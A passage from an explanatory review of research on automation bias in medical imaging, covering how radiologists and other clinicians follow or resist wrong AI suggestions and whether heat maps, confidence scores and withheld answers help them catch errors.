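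Another problem is that the readings with boxes always came last. The radiologists were then seeing the images for the fourth time, and familiarity alone might have helped them find a few more cancers. The four cancers in question had no boxes on them, because the sham AI had labelled them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved effort and left the radiologists with more attention for the unmarked ones. This is possible, but their experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of practice.

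The test of deletion was fairer, because some radiologists had the "deleted" session first and others had the "kept" session first. But the radiologists knew nobody would sue them over a research reading, and legal risk is much of the reason a permanent record might matter. The results justify a larger test of both changes, but they are too weak for a hospital to adopt either.

### Missed cancers and where readers look

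The best recent evidence comes from a mammography study that used real AI errors. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with commercial AI software from Lunit, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 mammograms from healthy women on which it had marked something suspicious.

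The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the software missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six. The journal *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026.

The readers also searched these mammograms slightly less with AI, their eyes pausing on 0.44 points per second compared with 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to this reduced search effort. But the difference adds up to less than one pause over a 25-second reading, which could hardly account for four or five extra missed cancers on its own. Some readers may have looked straight at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The overall rate of pauses cannot show whether this happened. The distinction matters because readers who never looked at the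 tumour need to search more thoroughly, while those who dismissed it need to put less weight on the absence of a mark.

Radiologists can search less of an image without reading it less accurately. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 breast radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they spent about a second longer on the area containing the tumour. Their overall accuracy improved and their reading time hardly changed, because the software had directed their attention to the right places. Taib and colleagues tested what happens when the software fails to do this.

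Their results on false alarms contradict the chest X-ray experiment. On the mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so the readers recalled fewer of these healthy women for further tests. One reason may be that Lunit's software scores each suspicious area out of 100 and marks anything that scores 10 or more. A low score can reassure a reader in a way that the word "Abnormal" cannot. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram with three marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI.

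A general shift in caution could also explain part of both results. If the readers recalled fewer women in the second round, they would miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms whatever the software displayed. The unaided round always came first, and only six mammograms were both healthy and unmarked, too few to test this explanation well. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another breast imaging experiment, found the same pattern with a smaller effect on missed cancers. With AI, sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%. Sensitivity fell much more on the cancers that Lunit's software missed, so a general shift is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

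Taib and colleagues advise companies to set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. They add that this should not produce more marks, because readers took 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. With a given algorithm, however, a more sensitive setting usually produces more marks. The advice also depends on readers dismissing false marks as well as these ten did, and the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did not do so.

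### Advice from a person and from a better AI

Some of this behaviour may have little to do with AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-ray cases online to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with findings and a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong. People had written all the advice, but the study labelled half of it as coming from an AI model and half as coming from an experienced radiologist.

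Both groups of doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and whether they thought it came from a person or a machine made no significant difference. The radiologists rated advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from AI, but they followed it just as much. A hospital therefore cannot assume that radiologists who say they are sceptical of AI will catch its mistakes.

Gaube and colleagues also looked for individuals who were especially easy to mislead. About 28% of the radiologists accepted both wrong diagnoses, and another 28% rejected both. Among the other doctors, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. With only two wrong cases per doctor, chance would produce much the same split. Radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses overall, and if each radiologist had an even chance of accepting each one, about 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both.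 The results therefore do not show that hospitals have a susceptible group whom they could identify and train. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible.

The experiment had no group working without advice, so we can't tell how many of the wrong diagnoses the doctors would have made anyway. The scoring was also generous, because doctors who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit even if their own diagnosis was wrong too. Some of the largest gaps in accuracy between doctors given good advice and those given bad advice were in cases with abnormalities in known blind spots, such as behind the heart and at the top of the lung. A plausible wrong answer seems to do the most harm where people already tend to forget to look, and lung cancers can be in those places too.

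Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, tested whether an AI's accuracy changes how readily people follow it. Thirty readers (20 chest radiologists and ten trainees) first read 120 chest X-rays without AI, half of them from patients with lung cancer. The researchers then divided the readers into two equally skilled groups, and both read the X-rays again, one with a high-accuracy AI and the other with a low-accuracy AI. The readers did not know there were two versions. One author works for Lunit.

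Accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.77 to 0.82 in the group with the better AI and stayed at 0.75 in the group with the weaker one. Readers changed their answer to follow the better AI in 67% of the cases that Lee and colleagues counted (224 of 334), and the weaker AI in 59% (229 of 386).

The readers were therefore somewhat more willing to follow the better AI, but they did not distinguish between the two very well. They adopted the weaker AI's suggestion more often than not and gained nothing overall, presumably because it introduced about as many mistakes as it corrected. The 67% includes every time a reader replaced a wrong answer with a right one, so it is not a rate of automation bias.

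### Does experience protect?

The most widely cited evidence on experience comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to categorize mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. It was right on the first ten, which served as training, and wrong on 12 of the next 40.

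| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for five or six of the 12 mammograms and the inexperienced ones for two or three. Experience clearly helped, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time. All the radiologists had AI suggestions throughout, so the gap of 37 to 60 percentage points can't be attributed to the wrong advice alone. Correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column, and the 12 mammograms may have been difficult ones.

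Experience seems to help most when the AI raises a false alarm. The inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than both other groups to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans, found a sharper contrast. Of the scans with false AI marks, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they could see the marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. These percentages are rough because each group made only 30 readings in each condition.

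When the AI misses something, experience appears to offer less protection. The readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment were mostly veterans, yet they missed nearly half of the cancers they could find without the AI. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser observed that experienced readers handled the false marks well but not the missed cancers. This is probably because expertise helps a specialist judge a spot that the software has marked, but nothing prompts her to use it where there is no mark. No experiment described here compared experienced and inexperienced readers on both types of error with enough cases to confirm this difference.

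Lee and colleagues, however, found no link between readers' characteristics, including their experience of AI, and their accuracy with AI. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, radiologists with more years in practice were more accurate overall but not measurably harder to mislead. Research on the older CAD software suggests that it harms the best readers most. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises a 2013 analysis by Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues, in which CAD lowered sensitivity by 14.5 percentage points among the six readers who were best at telling cancer from normal tissue and raised it by 1.6 points among the weakest.

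Less experienced clinicians also gain more when the AI is right. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested an accurate AI with eight pathologists diagnosing lung tissue samples. Accuracy rose by 12.5 percentage points among the four junior pathologists and by 4.4 among the four senior ones. The junior pathologists had more mistakes for the AI to correct. A hospital that discouraged its trainees from following AI would protect them from some errors but give up much of the benefit.

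### What test conditions do to the figures

The table compares the designs of the main experiments. In one, a mammography study led by Filippo Pesapane, researchers changed 30% of a real AI's suggestions by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*.

| Study | Cases | Clinicians analysed | Source of the wrong advice | Share of cases with wrong advice | Same clinicians tested without AI? |
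|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | 8 chest X-rays | 265 doctors | Written by people | 25% | No |
| Bernstein and colleagues, 2023 | 90 chest X-rays | 5 radiologists | Sham AI | 13% | Yes, always first |
| Dratsch and colleagues, 2023 | 40 mammograms | 27 radiologists | Sham AI | 30% | No |
| Lee and colleagues, 2023 | 120 chest X-rays | 30 radiologists and trainees | Two AI models | Depended on the model | Yes, always first |
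| Taib and colleagues, 2026 | 60 mammograms | 10 screening readers | Errors of a commercial AI | 47% | Yes, always first |
| Pesapane and colleagues, 2026 | 200 mammograms | 6 radiologists | Real AI, altered by researchers | 30% | Yes, always first |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | 658 lung tissue cases | 8 pathologists | Errors of a new AI | 2.3% | Yes, in random order |

The four early studies, from 2021 and 2023, established that wrong advice can mislead specialists, but three of them used advice that people had made up. The later experiments with real AI errors support the finding on missed cancers but cast doubt on the finding on false alarms. They also give a better idea of how much harm to expect when the AI is rarely wrong.

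A sham AI lets researchers decide which answers are wrong, but they may not choose the mistakes that real software would make. Radiologists working alone in the chest X-ray experiment found the four mislabelled cancers about 97% of the time, so these were easy cancers that good software would seldom miss. By comparison, readers working alone found 71% of the cancers that Lunit's software missed, and 46% of those that CAD missed in Alberdi's study.

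Bernstein and colleagues argue that their choice of easy cancers made the effect look smaller than it would be in practice, since radiologists are harder to dissuade from an obvious finding. The three experiments fit this argument. Given wrong advice, readers missed between a fifth and a third of the cancers they would otherwise have found in the chest X-ray experiment, 45% in Taib and colleagues' experiment and 54% in Alberdi's. However, the experiments used different readers and different kinds of image. The argument also does not apply to the eight false alarms, which the radiologists got wrong half the time when reading unaided.

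Researchers enrich their test sets with far more disease and far more AI errors than a clinic would see, because they would otherwise need thousands of images to observe a handful of mistakes. Enrichment makes the total harm look much larger than it would be in practice. Lunit's software missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test set. With a tool that missed only 10 in every 100, the same behaviour would deprive about three in 100 cancer patients of their diagnosis, as in the earlier worked example.

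Enrichment could also make readers more careful than they are at work, because they see the AI err often. Lee and colleagues' readers did follow the weaker AI a little less. A reader study can therefore overstate how many mistakes AI will cause radiologists to make while understating how likely they are to accept any particular AI error.

A high rate of disease also changes how people read images. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared its volunteers' unaided readings with radiologists' decisions about the same women during routine screening. The radiologists in routine screening had much lower sensitivity and much higher specificity than the volunteers. Volunteers who expect to find cancer call more images suspicious, so even the "without AI" figures in these experiments are poor guides to normal practice.

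The effect of reading images without consequences is harder to predict. A radiologist responsible for a real patient might search more carefully than a volunteer. She might also be more reluctant to contradict an AI result that a lawyer could later find in the file. For that reason, Bernstein and colleagues expect incorrect AI results to influence radiologists more in clinics. They acknowledge that the radiologists in their study often took part on research or administrative days, when they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift. The radiologists also saw only a front view of the chest and no medical history. None of these studies tested which influence is strongest.

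The AI in the trial by Guo and colleagues comes closest to the error rate of a good tool, although the trial concerned tissue samples, not scans. The AI displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong one in 93 of those 120 (78%). That figure overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In only 12 had the pathologist been right alone but given the AI's wrong answer when using it.

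The pathologists abandoned a correct answer after a wrong AI diagnosis in 12 readings, or 0.2% of the total, while the AI was associated with 477 corrections. But this harm was possible only when the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it. That was true of at most 39 of the 120 readings with a wrong AI diagnosis, so the pathologists abandoned the correct answer in at least 31% of them. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists followed 34% to 36% of the altered suggestions, with a range of about 28% to 42% across experience groups. The studies define the error differently and some of the similarity may be luck, but roughly one in three is a reasonable working estimate of how often specialists follow a wrong suggestion that they could have resisted.

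Research in working clinics can test whether such losses outweigh the gains. Older CAD software performed poorly. Roy and colleagues cite a 2007 population-scale study of mammography by Joshua Fenton and colleagues, in which the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. Modern AI has done better. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in the Swedish breast screening programme, where readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. If readers had missed many more cancers because the AI had not marked them, some would have come to light before the next screening round. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it.

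The Swedish result makes it unlikely that automation bias cancelled the benefit of AI in that programme, but it does not show how many women went undiagnosed because a reader trusted the software. Evidence on lung CT is less developed. The 2026 meta-analysis *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* found that AI improved radiologists' sensitivity for lung nodules, but four of the five studies that counted false positives per scan reported more of them with AI. The average gain in sensitivity could also hide worse detection of the nodules that the AI missed. The meta-analysis recommends caution in lung screening until large prospective trials are available.

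## Do explanations and confidence scores help clinicians catch AI errors?

Specialists seem to follow about one in three wrong suggestions that they could have resisted, and software designers have tried to lower that figure by showing more than the AI's answer. They hope that a radiologist who can see why the AI called a nodule malignant will reject the answer when the reason is bad. FDA guidance also asks developers to make the logic of their software transparent enough for clinicians to review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

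In experiments, explanations have mostly helped clinicians accept correct advice and have not reliably helped them reject wrong advice. Some explanations make people agree with a wrong answer more quickly.

### What the clinician sees

Some displays draw a box around an area of the image that influenced the advice, while others use a heat map to shade each area by how much it contributed. Deep learning models contain millions of adjustable numbers, so nobody can read the reasons for an answer directly. Developers usually produce the heat map with a separate calculation afterwards, so it is an estimate of what influenced the model. The clinician still has to work out what the model found in the highlighted areas.

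Boxes and heat maps are local explanations, because they concern one patient's image. A global explanation describes how the tool works in general. In imaging, the software can do this by showing a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, such as pneumonia, next to the patient's X-ray.

Other displays show the software's confidence, for example as a probability of cancer or the label "high confidence". In selective prediction, the software withholds answers that seem likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to the clinician.

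| Display | What the clinician sees | What she can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Box or heat map | The area that most influenced the answer | Whether the reported finding is there |
| Similar case | A typical image of the suggested diagnosis | Whether the two images look alike |
| List of features | A nodule's size, density and edge, for example | Whether each feature is right |
| Probability or confidence score | A number or a label | Nothing on the image itself |
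| Selective prediction | An answer, or a message that there is none | Nothing, since she has to decide alone |

None of these displays points to a cancer that the software missed, because a missed tumour gets no box and a heat map for a "normal" answer has no obvious place to highlight. Bernstein and colleagues suggested that boxes elsewhere might free up attention for unmarked areas, but their evidence was weak. Explanations are therefore better suited to preventing commission errors than omission errors, although the previous experiments found more consistent harm in missed cancers.

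### Boxes and similar cases on chest X-rays

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation, boxes and similar cases, in an online experiment, which the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) summarised in *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). The participants were 220 American doctors, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. They diagnosed the same eight chest X-ray cases that Gaube and colleagues had used, with advice from an invented AI called ChestAId. Each doctor received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. They opened the X-ray before the advice appeared, and could accept, modify or reject the advice.

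| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |

Doctors shown boxes were significantly more accurate when the advice was right. When it was wrong, both groups did badly, and the small difference between them could easily be due to chance. Each doctor saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a real difference in either direction.

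A doctor who rejected the wrong advice but made a different mistake also counted as wrong, unlike in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, so the low figures do not mean that three-quarters of the doctors accepted the advice. In one case the AI reported a lung nodule when the patient had a broken rib. Only eight of the 58 doctors who received this advice diagnosed the fracture, but even correct advice led to the right diagnosis only about half the time (87 of 161). This experiment had no group that worked without AI and no group that received AI advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either type of explanation is better than none.

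If an explanation exposes mistakes, doctors should spend longer on wrong advice than on correct advice. Prinster and colleagues found no evidence that the correctness of the advice affected how long doctors considered it. With boxes, doctors spent an average of 19.0 seconds on correct advice and 19.6 on wrong advice. With similar cases, they spent 22.7 and 23.5 seconds.

They also combined speed and agreement into a measure they called "simple trust", which is high when a doctor quickly adopts the AI's answer. Boxes raised simple trust whether the AI was right or wrong. The increase for wrong answers suggests that the doctors were not checking effectively. The increase for correct answers may not reflect carelessness, because a box also makes a finding faster to check.

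The doctors seemed unaware of the effect, since the type of explanation made no significant difference to how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. A hospital that asks its radiologists whether they like the boxes therefore won't learn whether the boxes make them less careful.

### Heat maps and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan gave explanations a better chance to work by using heat maps that should have made the AI's mistake visible. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause.

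Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with one the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps. According to the University of Michigan, the heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

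The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not. The interval for this difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps may have had no effect or may have recovered a useful part of the lost accuracy. The results make a full recovery very unlikely.

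Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand both the heat map and what it implies about the model. This is hard with a chest X-ray because it flattens the chest into one image. A highlighted patch over a rib also lies over lung, so a clinician looking for pneumonia could think it supports the diagnosis. The participants also weren't radiologists, who might have been more suspicious of the pattern.

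In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 radiologists in the United States to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had one. All the radiologists saw a score from a real AI model, and about half also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with heat maps and 79.1% without them.

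With heat maps, the radiologists raised fewer false alarms but did not find more lesions. Specificity rose from about 68% to about 77%, while sensitivity was 90.4% in both groups.

The heat maps also didn't help radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Radiologists with heat maps agreed with 82.1% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 72.4% for those without them, but overruled only 50.8% of its wrong answers, compared with 57.7%. Judging by the AI's accuracy figures, it was wrong on just five of the 50 X-rays, so the difference in overruling amounts to about a third of an X-ray per radiologist. That is too small to show that heat maps made radiologists more gullible, and it doesn't support the hope that heat maps would make them more critical.

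### Feature lists and tutorials for lung nodules

Ewals and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, tested a different AI explanation on CT scans. Twenty radiologists and trainees from seven Dutch hospitals looked for nodules on seven scans, estimated the chance of cancer and recommended follow-up. They could then revise their answers after seeing the AI's findings. Half saw the AI's marks along with a benign or malignant label for each nodule and a confidence level. The other half also saw a list of each nodule's diameter, density, edge and location. Several of the researchers worked for Philips, which makes medical imaging equipment.

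The list did not significantly change how often the radiologists revised their assessments. It did lower their trust in the AI, which did not fall in the group without the list. Some radiologists had noticed that nodules with the same listed features received different predictions, and they could not see why.

The list described the nodule accurately, but it could not show participants the AI's reasons, because two expert radiologists had written the features, not the model. The participants did not know this. The list still exposed a real inconsistency, and Ewals and colleagues suggest that the loss of trust may have been appropriate.

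Clinicians' trust in AI is useful only if it falls when the AI is unreliable, though many researchers would count that loss of trust as a failure. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, a systematic review, examined seven medical imaging studies and found that explanations were linked to greater trust in four. An explanation that raises trust in every answer, including the wrong ones, makes automation bias worse.

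Using the AI raised the radiologists' confidence much more often than it changed their answers. In 140 assessments, they changed the number of nodules they reported 27 times and their follow-up advice 12 times, but they became more confident in the nodules they had found 75 times. Seven of the follow-up changes corrected a mistake and one introduced a mistake, so correct recommendations rose from 94 to 100. The AI probably helped a little, but not enough to justify such a widespread rise in confidence.

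All the radiologists first completed a tutorial on the AI's strengths and weaknesses, with example scans of false marks and missed nodules. Their average score on an 11-question test of their understanding of the AI rose from 5.7 to 8.6. It did not rise further after they used the AI on seven scans, which suggests that hospitals cannot rely on brief use to teach staff a tool's limits. A tutorial that added questions and feedback worked no better than a passive one. Because every radiologist had some tutorial, the experiment cannot show whether better understanding led to better decisions.

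### What a confidence score means

A probability score can be useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of nodules with a score of 30% turn out to be cancer. A radiologist could then spend more time on the uncertain cases. But she cannot judge the calibration from the image, and scores mean different things on different products. On the scale that Senoner and colleagues used, 100 meant that the X-ray almost certainly had no lesion, and anything below 90 was suspicious. Lunit's mammography software gives higher scores to more suspicious areas, so a score of 95 would be alarming there but reassuring on the scale Senoner and colleagues used.

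Confidence labels can also mislead. In Ewals and colleagues' experiment, a nodule that the AI called malignant with "high confidence" had a 38% chance of being malignant, and one it called malignant with "low confidence" had a 25% chance. The radiologists could see these percentages, which were reasonable for a rare disease. But a busy reader who noticed only the word "high" would have assumed that most nodules with that label were malignant, when most would have been harmless.

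AI models can also be badly calibrated. Sarah Verboom, who studies breast screening, said in an RSNA press release that a model's estimated probability of cancer is not always a good guide to its certainty, because "deep neural networks tend to be overconfident in their predictions".

Prinster and colleagues' experiment included confidence scores, but it could not test whether informative scores help. The researchers picked each score at random between 65% and 94%, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the scores could not help doctors decide which advice to reject. The scores still seemed to affect behaviour. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes as explanations than with similar cases only if the AI's confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. The boxes were also drawn more precisely at high confidence, so the scores may not have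 caused the difference.

### When the software withholds its answer

Selective prediction is meant to prevent automation bias by hiding the AI answers most likely to mislead clinicians. Researchers have usually tested it by simulation. They collect separate answers from clinicians and an AI, then calculate how the two would perform together if the AI withheld some of its answers. They assume that clinicians who get no answer from the AI behave as they would without it.

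In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, again using patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three simulated patients without AI, then six with it. For every patient, the AI gave separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. One group saw all the scores, while the other saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of some of them.

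The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden. No hospital could do this, because the software cannot identify which of its answers are wrong. A real system has to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would show some confident mistakes and hide more correct answers. The experiment therefore measured how clinicians respond to a nearly ideal version of selective prediction.

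The table covers only the predictions that the researchers had selected for withholding.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patient had the condition but went untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patient was treated for a condition they did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to the level without AI. It did not reduce undertreatment, which was as common after the message as after a mostly wrong set of predictions. Overall accuracy was between that of the other two conditions. It was not statistically significantly different from accuracy without AI, but the increase in undertreatment was statistically significant. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unnecessary one, so a modest gain in average accuracy could still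 leave patients worse off than if clinicians had no AI.

The clinicians had been told what the message meant, and before they could continue, they had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues offer two possible reasons why many still leaned towards no treatment. Some may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent. Others may have focused on the scores they could see. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, a clinician already has one explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may not look for another.

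In everyday use, clinicians would have another reason to find a blank screen reassuring, because it usually means the patient is healthy and they learn to relax when they see one. With selective prediction, a blank screen can also mean almost the opposite, that the tool was too uncertain to give an answer. Suppose a tool sorts the 1,000 hypothetical chest X-rays from the earlier example, 30 of which show cancer, into three groups.

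| Tool's output | X-rays | Cancers | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 80 | 18 | About 1 in 4 |
| Withheld | 100 | 9 | About 1 in 11 |
| Clear | 820 | 3 | About 1 in 270 |

Patients whose results the tool withholds are about 25 times more likely to have cancer than patients whose X-rays it clears. A radiologist who treats the two groups alike will read the higher-risk X-rays less carefully than she should. A label such as "not assessed, read in full" would be safer than a blank, but the clinicians in the experiment saw an explicit message and still undertreated patients.

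Familiarity with decision-support tools may help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one before, withholding raised undertreatment by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 points among the 181 who had not. The experienced group contained more physicians, but that alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because undertreatment rose by 11 points among physicians overall. The experienced users were also older and more often male, and the researchers did not test these subgroup differences for statistical significance.

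### An uncertainty display for mammograms

Researchers presented a related idea at the RSNA conference that ended on 3 December 2026. Their software sorts mammograms into three zones: one where a positive AI result is reliable, one where a negative result is reliable, and an uncertain one where radiologists should rely on their own assessment. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an average sensitivity of 95% (93% in the article's summary), compared with 73.3% for standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading. Specificity did not differ significantly.

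These figures are best read as a measure of the system's performance on test images. Hall does not say how often radiologists accepted a wrong answer from the "reliable" zones, or whether they searched the uncertain mammograms as carefully as they would have without AI. It is also unclear whether the 95% includes the uncertain mammograms. Leaving them out would make the system look more accurate than it is, because they are probably the hardest. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that larger reader studies were needed.

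The test set also had a far higher proportion of cancer cases than a screening clinic would. Only 66.4% of the mammograms that unassisted readers called negative were free of cancer, compared with more than 99% in real screening.

Verboom and colleagues applied a similar idea to the records of 41,469 mammography examinations. In their proposed system, the AI alone decides whether to recall a woman if it is confident, and otherwise two radiologists read the examination. This would have reduced the number of examinations radiologists read by 38.1%. But *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* notes that a study of past records cannot show how radiologists would behave when the mix of cases they read changed.

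### Which displays help with checking

Heat maps did help people catch AI errors in a second experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected images of circuit boards for defects. Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 86.4% for those who saw only a score. In their discussion, Senoner and colleagues write that heat maps helped "domain experts" overrule wrong predictions, but they found this benefit only among the factory workers, not the radiologists.

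The most likely reason is that the workers could look at the spot on the board that the heat map highlighted and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow on a chest X-ray still has to decide whether it is a tumour, and the highlighting may make a harmless shadow look more suspicious. The factory's AI was also more accurate than the one for X-rays, so the comparison is not exact.

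*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* gives some support to this interpretation. TNM staging describes a tumour's size and how far the cancer has spread. Radiologists interviewed about three types of explanation said that one type let them verify individual lesions, but not the reasoning used to assign a stage from them. The explanation they trusted most followed clinical reasoning more closely but took more mental effort to use.

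For lung nodules, the most useful display may therefore be the outline that measuring software draws on a CT scan. A radiologist can see when the outline is wrong and reject the volume calculated from it. She cannot check a malignancy score by looking at the scan, because only a tissue sample or a later scan will show whether the score was right. This is an inference, since none of these experiments tested outlines.

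Boxes and heat maps marking suspected disease seem mainly to make clinicians more likely to accept the AI's answer. This helps when the AI is accurate, especially if it reduces false alarms. Doctors who were shown similar cases took longer but were not measurably better at resisting wrong advice. A well-calibrated confidence score could direct attention to doubtful cases, but a hospital should test this with its own readers before relying on it. It should also measure how many cancers those readers miss when the software withholds its answer.

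## When radiologist and AI disagree in practice, who is right?

AI tools raise many more false alarms than radiologists do. But when the two disagreed about the X-ray of a patient who turned out to have lung cancer, it was usually the AI that had flagged it as abnormal. Both findings come mainly from one English trial of 93,326 chest X-rays. They do not establish how many cancers hospitals could have diagnosed sooner by acting on more of the AI's flags.

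Most of the experiments described so far tested what clinicians do with wrong advice. In everyday work, clinicians also reject correct advice. This under-reliance can harm patients as much as automation bias does, and it is easier to overlook because a radiologist who overrules the software seems to be exercising the independent judgement that hospitals want.

### How radiologists weigh the AI against their own reading

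Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured under-reliance in 227 radiologists, most recruited through companies that report scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of each abnormality. They saw some X-rays with no other information, and others with the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions or both. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model that analyses only the image.

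Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. The main results concern cloudy areas in the lung and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest, two broad findings that are not specific to cancer.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates moved closer to those predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

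The average effect was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, or when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist had already been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. Their model uses odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

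Final log-odds = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (radiologist's own log-odds)

A radiologist who correctly combined her own assessment with the AI's prediction would give each a weight of 1. Suppose she puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, or odds of one to four, and the AI's prediction adds information that should multiply those odds by four. Her estimate should rise to 50%, but with the weights in the formula it rises only to about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

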